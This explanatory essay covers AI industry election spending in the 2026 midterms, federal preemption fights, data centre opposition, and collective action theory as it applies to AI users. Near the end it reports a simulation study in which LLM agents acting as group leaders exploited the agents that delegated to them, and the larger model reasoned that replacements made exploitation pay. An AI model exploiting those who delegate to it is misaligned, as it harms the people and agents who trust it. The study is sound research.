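Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. That month, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze and warning that technology companies would use one in court to strike down state measures. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states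 from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still make rules for the organisations and people who use AI, so they would keep some control over delegation by large adopters.

The November midterms gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the bill's federal rules a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in place. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. At a panel that day, Fiefia and the head of EPIC doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

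The fallback in Romer and Rosenthal's model helps explain this record. If Congress does nothing, there are no comprehensive federal rules, but the states keep theirs. A company that mainly wants to avoid federal regulation can accept that outcome, and needs only 41 of the 100 senators to block most bills. A company that wants Congress to preempt state laws needs a new federal law, so it faces the same obstacle as the people who want to regulate it. Congressional inaction also becomes less attractive to the industry as states add laws, and CCIA counted 131 new ones in 2025.

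### Who paid for the election campaigns

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

Leading the Future generally opposes strict AI regulation and wants a single national approach. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gives as an individual. Its affiliate Think Big supports Democrats, and another affiliate supports Republicans. Two former members of Congress set up the rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stricter oversight. The network's central organisation is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which is linked to three super PACs.

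Reports of the networks' size differ because they mix up what donors have promised, what a group has received and what it has spent. In early 2026, for instance, Leading the Future announced that it had raised more than $125 million. But in June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* still put the amount raised at just over $75 million, so the earlier figure probably included promises.

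| | Promised or planned | Raised | Spent on the midterms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million in commitments | Over $100 million by late June | At least $54 million |
| Public First | A goal of $75 million | Over $80 million by summer | Over $63 million, by its own count |

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* shows that the group announced that total before the July gift, when Anthropic had given at most a quarter of it. With the July gift, Anthropic had supplied $40 million of at least $100 million. Scripps News, however, reports that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic.

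Anthropic says that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate, so the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) is misleading. But the gifts can still affect elections indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for a group's polling and policy advertisements, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

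If Public First really spent all $63 million on promoting candidates, the money must have come from other donors, many of whom the public can't identify. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculates that, early in the campaign, Public First Action had already passed its super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors other than Anthropic. As a nonprofit, it doesn't have to name them. The Public First network wants AI companies to be more transparent, but it was less transparent about its own election money than Leading the Future. Leading the Future names everyone who gives to its super PAC, although it also funds a nonprofit with undisclosed donors.

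### Counting winners

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 (85 percent) won, according to Bloomberg's post-election count, which NDTV Profit published. Two of the group's other races were still undecided at the time of the count. Public First backed 17 candidates, and ten (59 percent) won.

These rates are a poor guide to what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. A group whose spending had no effect would still expect 42 winners out of 48 if it backed 40 candidates who each had a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each had an even chance. If such a group backed 17 candidates in even contests, it would expect eight or nine winners, so ten might reflect a small real effect or just good luck. A fair comparison would have to account for each candidate's odds before the spending and for the Democratic landslide, which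 probably explains some of the wins on both lists.

Spending on likely winners may still give a company access to members of Congress, which is valuable if it wants to weaken or block a bill. But the winners don't always support their funders' positions. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". The super PAC also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. It spent another $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state.

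Election money may also work by scaring politicians who are never targeted. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024 and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000. Doug Calidas, who works for a group that favours AI regulation, told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were scared of a repeat. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members now fear voters more than they fear pro-AI spending. Both claims are hard to check from outside. If a legislator quietly drops a bill for fear of this spending, there is no vote or race to count.

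The two networks together spent about $117 million, which was also less than Fairshake ($166 million) or Elon Musk (more than $445 million) spent in the same election.

### The Alex Bores primary

The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of advanced AI to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. Leading the Future made him its main target. Its early advertisements appealed to Democrats who disliked Trump's immigration policy by attacking Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities.

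Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to Bloomberg. The $15 million figure is somewhat uncertain, because shortly before the vote Michigan Public reported that the two networks' combined spending on the race was just over $15 million. Either Public First spent heavily at the end or one of the counts is wrong.

The winner, Micah Lasher, also supports regulation. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin isn't neutral, but Michigan Public also thought the flood of messages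 had mainly made Bores better known. If so, Bores might have lost badly without the $8 million spent against him.

The campaign against Bores may also have cost Leading the Future more in donations than it spent. After the primary, Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation, about three times what the group had spent against Bores, following strong objections from OpenAI's employees. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't give again.

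A candidate's defeat can still discourage other candidates. Molly White, an independent researcher, argued before the vote that one new member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the winning side would use the race to threaten other candidates. Few seem to have seen it as a threat. On the same day as the vote, Fiefia won his primary in Utah after criticising AI super PACs.

### Which side were the voters on?

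By election day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NBC's exit poll. More than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. The midterms are an unusual case for Olson's theory because people with tiny individual stakes were paying attention, and voting takes much less time and money than lobbying.

The poll doesn't show which laws these voters want, because it asked about AI and data centres together, and someone angry about her electricity bill may have no opinion on safety audits. But the answers are hard to read as support for lighter regulation, so Public First was probably closer to most voters than Leading the Future was on the general direction of policy.

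OpenAI's president and Anthropic put tens of millions of dollars into opposing PAC networks, whereas Olson expected market rivals to become political allies. Both are concentrated interests on preemption and safety rules, but Anthropic wanted something that many voters also wanted. Without Anthropic, the pro-regulation side would have had less money. In The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Colin McGlynn of the campaign group Demand Progress Action says he would rather have no such PACs, but while they exist he prefers that some of the money support regulation.

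That doesn't make Anthropic the public's representative. Its announcement of the first gift lists four priorities: transparency for advanced models, federal rules that don't weaken state protections, controls on chip exports, and measures against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The list omits job losses and electricity prices, which worry many voters. Users also can't vote Anthropic out of this role. If the company decided next year that regulation had become too expensive, it could stop giving, and users would again have the weak lobbying that Olson's theory predicts for large, dispersed groups.

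Stigler would ask what Anthropic gains. Anthropic says the policies are not for its own benefit, since they mean more scrutiny of companies like it, and that they would spare smaller developers. But even with small developers exempt, Anthropic could still gain an advantage over rivals of its own size. Its call for a law on pacing later met the same suspicion. White thinks the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

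A clearer sign would be how Anthropic acts on a measure that the public wants and that would cost Anthropic more than its rivals. A charge on automated tasks might be such a measure, because much of Anthropic's business comes from companies that use its models to automate work. Neither super PAC network campaigned mainly for limits on delegation. They argued about how developers should test and disclose their models and whether Washington or the states should make the rules, so winning all of those arguments would not necessarily let Public First give the office worker her two days back.

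### Does policy follow the money?

The American states offer a rough version of the fourth test, which compares the laws of similar governments after different amounts of lobbying. Connecticut passed a law that the technology industry opposed, Colorado weakened one, and Utah's legislature failed to pass one. But Colorado was facing a federal lawsuit, and Utah's Republican legislators had received a letter from a Republican White House. To separate these pressures from the effect of lobbying, researchers would need to know how much companies spent in each state and compare more than three states.

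The absence of a federal law is consistent with the view that organised companies can block what most people want. It is also consistent with ordinary gridlock, since Congress was passing little in 2026. Gridlock hurt the industry too, because Congress had still not granted preemption, the industry's most prominent request, despite nearly a year and a half of lobbying, executive orders and election spending since the 99–1 vote.

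The FRONTIER Act could provide better evidence of the industry's influence in 2027. CCIA wants one standard for the whole country, but the bill sets a floor that lets stricter state laws survive. If a Democratic Congress removed that protection for state laws after an election in which most voters said they were worried about AI, that would be a stronger sign of influence than any of the races the industry's super PACs won.

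## Whether many small users can organise

In the liability example, 1.2 billion users could match the providers' campaign for about eight cents each, but Olson's theory predicts that they won't, because they are a latent group. Yet some groups of ordinary people have changed what AI companies do. Residents have stopped data centres, screenwriters have won limits on AI in their contract, and OpenAI's employees seem to have cost a super PAC 25 million dollars. Olson's critics explain such successes in several ways, some more hopeful for users than others.

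### Large groups and latent groups

The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Collective Action* (1982) that Olson had confused the size of a group with its ability to act. He thought this ability depended on k, the smallest number of members who would gain by providing the good themselves even if nobody else helped. According to Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of anonymous student notes whose host doesn't vouch for them, a group is privileged if k is 1 and latent if k is larger, and intermediate groups have a k only slightly above 1.

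In Olson's property example, the campaign costs 100,000 dollars. The owner who would save 150,000 dollars can pay for it alone, so k is 1. With twelve equal owners, k is 2, and with a thousand householders who would each save 1,000 dollars, it is about 100. If the rebate also covered another 9,000 householders, saving each of them 1,000 dollars, and the campaign cost the same, the group would be ten times as large but k would still be about 100. It would rise to 1,000 only if all 10,000 had to share the original million dollars in savings.

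Size therefore hurts a group when its members divide a fixed gain, and otherwise may not matter. This doesn't help the AI users much, because each loses $10 and the campaign costs $100 million, so k is 10 million however many other users there are. But it suggests looking for exceptions among campaigns that are cheap or in which each person has a lot to lose.

### When a larger group has an advantage

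The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver went further in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993). A few unusually committed or wealthy people often pay for most of a collective good, and a larger group is likelier to contain them. If each person has a probability q of being willing to pay for a campaign alone, the chance that a group of n people includes at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

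If 1 in 100,000 users would organise the others, a group of 1,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, while a group of a million almost certainly includes at least one.

A critical mass of committed users can provide a good for everyone only if providing it takes about the same resources however many people benefit. A law meets this condition, because a campaign for it costs no more if it protects a million people than if it protects a thousand. Restraint doesn't meet it, because users can't hold back on everyone else's behalf. If ten very committed users out of 1,000 stop delegating, 99 percent of the delegation continues. A critical mass could therefore change the rules for delegation much more easily than it could reduce delegation by example.

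The few who pay also choose what to campaign for, as Anthropic did when it left job losses off its list of priorities.

### Groups that make their own rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had managed a commons for generations without selling it or handing it to the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 allowed each villager to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed over the winter. Villagers could check this by counting one another's cows. Successful groups like this one tended to know who belonged, let members help make the rules, watch for cheating and punish a first offence lightly.

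The groups Ostrom studied ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, so some were large. But most weren't latent in Olson's sense, because their members could notice what others did.

Some workplaces could meet her conditions. The software company where human code review declined records who reviewed each change, so a team there could agree on a minimum amount of human review and see who was breaking the agreement. But the team could not change the output target that gave reviewers so much to read. Colleagues can govern only the delegation decisions their employer leaves to them. Törbel could keep outsiders off its commons, but colleagues cannot stop other companies from delegating, which also weakens their bargaining power.

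### Who pays and who benefits

James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, thought that how people organise depends on how widely a policy spreads its costs and benefits. He set out four types of politics in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). The AI examples here are new and not Wilson's.

| | A few people bear the costs | Many people share the costs |
|---|---|---|
| A few people benefit | Interest-group politics: a union and employers bargain over AI | Client politics: a law frees providers from liability |
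| Many people benefit | Entrepreneurial politics: a law makes AI developers pay for safety audits | Majoritarian politics: a rule makes every business have a person check routine AI decisions |

Olson's theory fits client politics best. It has more trouble with entrepreneurial politics, in which the public gets a law that a powerful industry opposes. Wilson's explanation was that a skilled campaigner can act for people who never organise, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. Hardin also considered such political entrepreneurs, but thought they explained how groups survive better than how they start. (The author of the student notes suspects he was wrong about this.)

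A general limit on delegation would probably combine the two types in the bottom row. Providers would have a reason to fight it because they would lose sales. The public it was meant to protect would face many of the other drawbacks, such as slower service and higher prices. This would make it harder to campaign for than car safety.

### Opposition to data centres

A data centre concentrates on its neighbours harms that AI otherwise spreads thinly across many people. Those neighbours may face noise, heavy water use and higher electricity bills, and they usually have a local board to complain to. If opposing a permit costs 5,000 dollars and each household expects to lose 1,000, only about five households need to share the cost for opposition to be worthwhile. Neighbours can also see who comes to the hearing and who stays away.

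Each success makes the next campaign easier, because other towns can copy it. *Q1 2026*, a report by Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks the opposition, describes a set of tactics that communities have now learned. The number of active groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, according to Fortune (2026). In July, opponents held 142 protests in 42 states in one weekend. The movement is national, but its groups are small enough to avoid much of Olson's problem.

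Estimates of what local opponents of data centers have achieved vary a lot. Data Center Watch counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed from January to March 2026. For the next three months, its figures were 45 projects and $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. It puts their total value at $260 billion or more by the end of September, with half of that in the third quarter.

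Other figures for the third quarter are much lower. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the climate company Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition, compared with seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts halted investment at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's estimate. The dollar totals are especially uncertain because many developers don't disclose what they plan to spend. But all three trackers found much more disruption than in 2025.

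It is less clear what the opponents object to. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, 67 percent cited rising energy bills and 59 percent thought companies would keep most of the gains from AI (Bove 2026, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*). Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, believes that many opponents object to AI itself and see stopping data centres as a way to stop it.

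The survey's best-known figure is that only 8 percent of opponents said they lived near a data centre. This seems to support him, but it probably counts only the people who were sure they did. The Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of one. People who live farther away can also worry about electricity prices, since a utility can spread the cost of new power lines across a whole region.

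A better way to tell opponents' motives apart is to see who stops objecting when a company offers to cover the energy costs of its data centres, as OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to do. Opponents who were worried about their bills might then drop their objections, but those who wanted less AI would not. If most opponents accept such offers, the movement will have changed who pays for data centres without reducing how much people delegate to AI.

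Even people who care only about their bills could reduce delegation if they made computing scarce enough to raise its price. Adopters would then automate fewer tasks, as they did when a monopoly provider charged a markup. But a higher price discourages the least profitable uses of AI first, and those may not be the most harmful. Developers may also build elsewhere. The largest technology companies were still on course to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that developers have begun to fight local opposition, with some success already.

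### The screenwriters' contract

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, dealt with delegation more directly. About 11,500 writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, mainly over pay and staffing but also over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio can't require a writer to use AI, but she may choose to use it if the studio agrees. A studio that gives her AI-generated material has to tell her, and it can't use that material as a reason to reduce her pay or credit.

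These terms give the writer a better fallback, because she can refuse AI and keep her job. They also reduce what the studio saves by starting with a machine's draft, so its benefit from delegating, b, falls. The contract doesn't ban AI, and a writer who wants its help can still use it.

The Guild had solved the free-rider problem long before AI became an issue. Its agreements with the studios require the writers they employ to join or pay fees, and the Guild can punish members who work during a strike. These are selective incentives of the kind Olson described. Hardin objected that such incentives can't explain how a union begins, since it has to exist before it can negotiate compulsory fees. The Guild had existed since the 1930s, so the writers didn't have to form a new organisation to respond to AI.

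Few other workers are in that position. Only about a tenth of American employees belong to a union, and the office worker probably doesn't. A right to refuse AI would also do little for her if her report were still due at noon, so her contract would have to cover the deadline. The writers' strike succeeded at a time when studios couldn't produce usable scripts without writers. Other workers may need to win such terms before AI makes employers less dependent on them.

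### OpenAI's employees and the cancelled donation

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, to which he and his wife Anna had already given $25 million. In May 2026, employees unhappy about the connection questioned OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, at a tense meeting, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June the company published a statement distancing itself from the group. Staff had warned in internal messages, obtained by the news site Semafor, that Brockman's support was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, Emarat Al Youm (2026) reports.

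The Brockmans had backed out of the second donation by September, when the New York Times reported it. Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). His explanation fits the view that employees changed his mind, though the super PAC's bad publicity after the Bores primary may have contributed. But the employees didn't recover the first $25 million, and Leading the Future kept spending.

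Complaining to a manager takes far less effort than running an election campaign, and the employees already shared a workplace and a messaging system. They were also hard to replace. Losing a leading researcher to Anthropic hurts OpenAI more than losing one ChatGPT subscriber, because a rival gains her skills. A fairly small number of employees therefore had leverage that millions of customers lack.

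Self-interest explains their behaviour less well. Employees who own shares in an AI company might profit from lighter regulation, yet *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance. They gave an average of about $31,000 each, for a benefit they would share with everyone. Olson admitted that his theory was weaker for people with moral motives, and these donors seem to be an example.

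But speaking up at work can be risky. OpenAI later fired three outspoken safety researchers, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information and denies punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this. The case had no reported connection with the donation, but employees considering organising may still take it as a warning.

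Guardrails Alliance fits Wilson's entrepreneurial politics. Two Democratic operatives founded it in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future, and its website lists union members, AI safety researchers and progressives among its backers, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). A former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of Leading the Future's main funders, also gave money. A super PAC doesn't need thousands of dues-paying members, so a critical mass of donors can be enough. But Guardrails Alliance was small and spent only $285,000 supporting Bores. It wants candidates who favour tighter safety rules for frontier AI companies, and such rules could pass without reducing the number of tasks people hand to AI. The OpenAI employees were likewise objecting to their president's politics, and many of them build the systems people delegate to.

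### Could AI agents organise users?

AI might make it cheaper for dispersed people to act together. A user's agent could find others with the same complaint, compare their evidence and draft a submission to a regulator. If this cut the cost of the users' campaign from $100 million to $1 million, k would fall from 10 million people to 100,000. A group of 100,000 is still latent, and the providers' campaign would probably get cheaper too.

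Agents could also collect pledges of eight cents from each user, payable only if enough others pledged the same. Nobody would then waste money on a campaign that never started, although each user would still prefer that the others reached the target without her. Most people might pledge anyway if their agent did it by default, since refusing would hardly be worth the trouble to save eight cents. But the provider usually chooses an agent's defaults, and it has little reason to choose one that funds a campaign against it.

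Giving everyone a personal AI representative, which is close to a remedy Kulveit and colleagues suggest, would not eliminate this problem. Companies and governments would have representatives too, and could afford more capable ones. A company's agents can share everything they know and work towards one goal, while users' agents serve people who want different things and would each prefer to rely on others' contributions. People could become better at defending their interests and still lose ground to organisations that improved faster. However, AI representatives might be much better than people at reaching agreements. A government could also give every citizen an equally capable one, though citizens would first need to win the political fight for that system without its help.

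Users would also have to trust whoever led them. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies this problem with AI agents that delegate to one another. Each agent can act alone and lose 1 per round, or join a group that splits this loss equally. Members other than the leader also lose 0.6 per round by giving up control. Splitting the loss between two members saves each only 0.5, so a non-leader gains from joining only in groups of three or more.

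The leader can exploit a member by taking 0.4 from her in each of five rounds, after which she leaves. With later rounds discounted slightly, he gains about 1.96. But if nobody replaces her, each remaining member has to cover a larger share of the cost, and this increase is smaller in larger groups. In a group of seven, the leader's share rises from 1/7 to 1/6 and he loses about 2.26 over time, which is more than he gained. He would lose only 1.70 in a group of eight and about 0.11 in a group of 30, so exploiting her benefits him in both.

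Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents based on GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. Five began with everyone in one group and five with everyone alone. All ten had periods with at least two groups of three to seven agents, but the groups kept growing, exploiting their members and breaking up. After the first period, leaders exploited members 53 percent of the time in the simulations that began with one group and 42 percent in the others. In the simulations that began with one group, leaders took more than the whole gain from cooperating, which left members worse off than if they had stayed alone. In the others, members kept 8 percent of the gain.

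Given the same decisions, a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, started new exploitation in 42 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for Luna. When only Sol did so, it often wrote in its explanation that new members would replace those who left. The simple calculation above does not allow for replacements, so leaving is a weaker threat in the simulations than in that calculation.

The experiment can't show whether AI would help residents or workers organise, because its agents played for points under fixed rules and no people were involved. But it does give a reason to doubt that easier organising would be enough, since a leader with a billion followers would lose almost nothing when one of them left. Members would need some way to leave together or to audit and replace the leader, as union members can by voting.

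### The public's side of the fourth test

Researchers can use data centres to apply the fourth test, which compares similar governments under different amounts of pressure, to citizens as well as companies. Pew found that people's views on data centres depend little on whether they live near one, and in an August 2026 Heatmap poll, 75 percent of Americans said they would oppose one near their home, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Widespread dislike alone evidently doesn't stop construction. Developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026. If uncontested projects in similar places went ahead far more often, this would be good evidence that small users can change the outcome by organising.

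Researchers making that comparison would have to compare projects with similar finances and access to power, because residents may fight hardest where a project is already weak. They would also have to check whether a cancelled project reappeared somewhere else, because developers sometimes propose more sites than they mean to use.

The same test would be harder to run on delegation, because few groups have bargained over it. The closest equivalent to the data-centre comparison would be to compare staff who do the same work with the same AI tools, some with a union contract that lets them refuse AI and some without. If both groups handed over about the same amount of work to AI, the right to refuse would have mattered less than convenient tools or tight deadlines.
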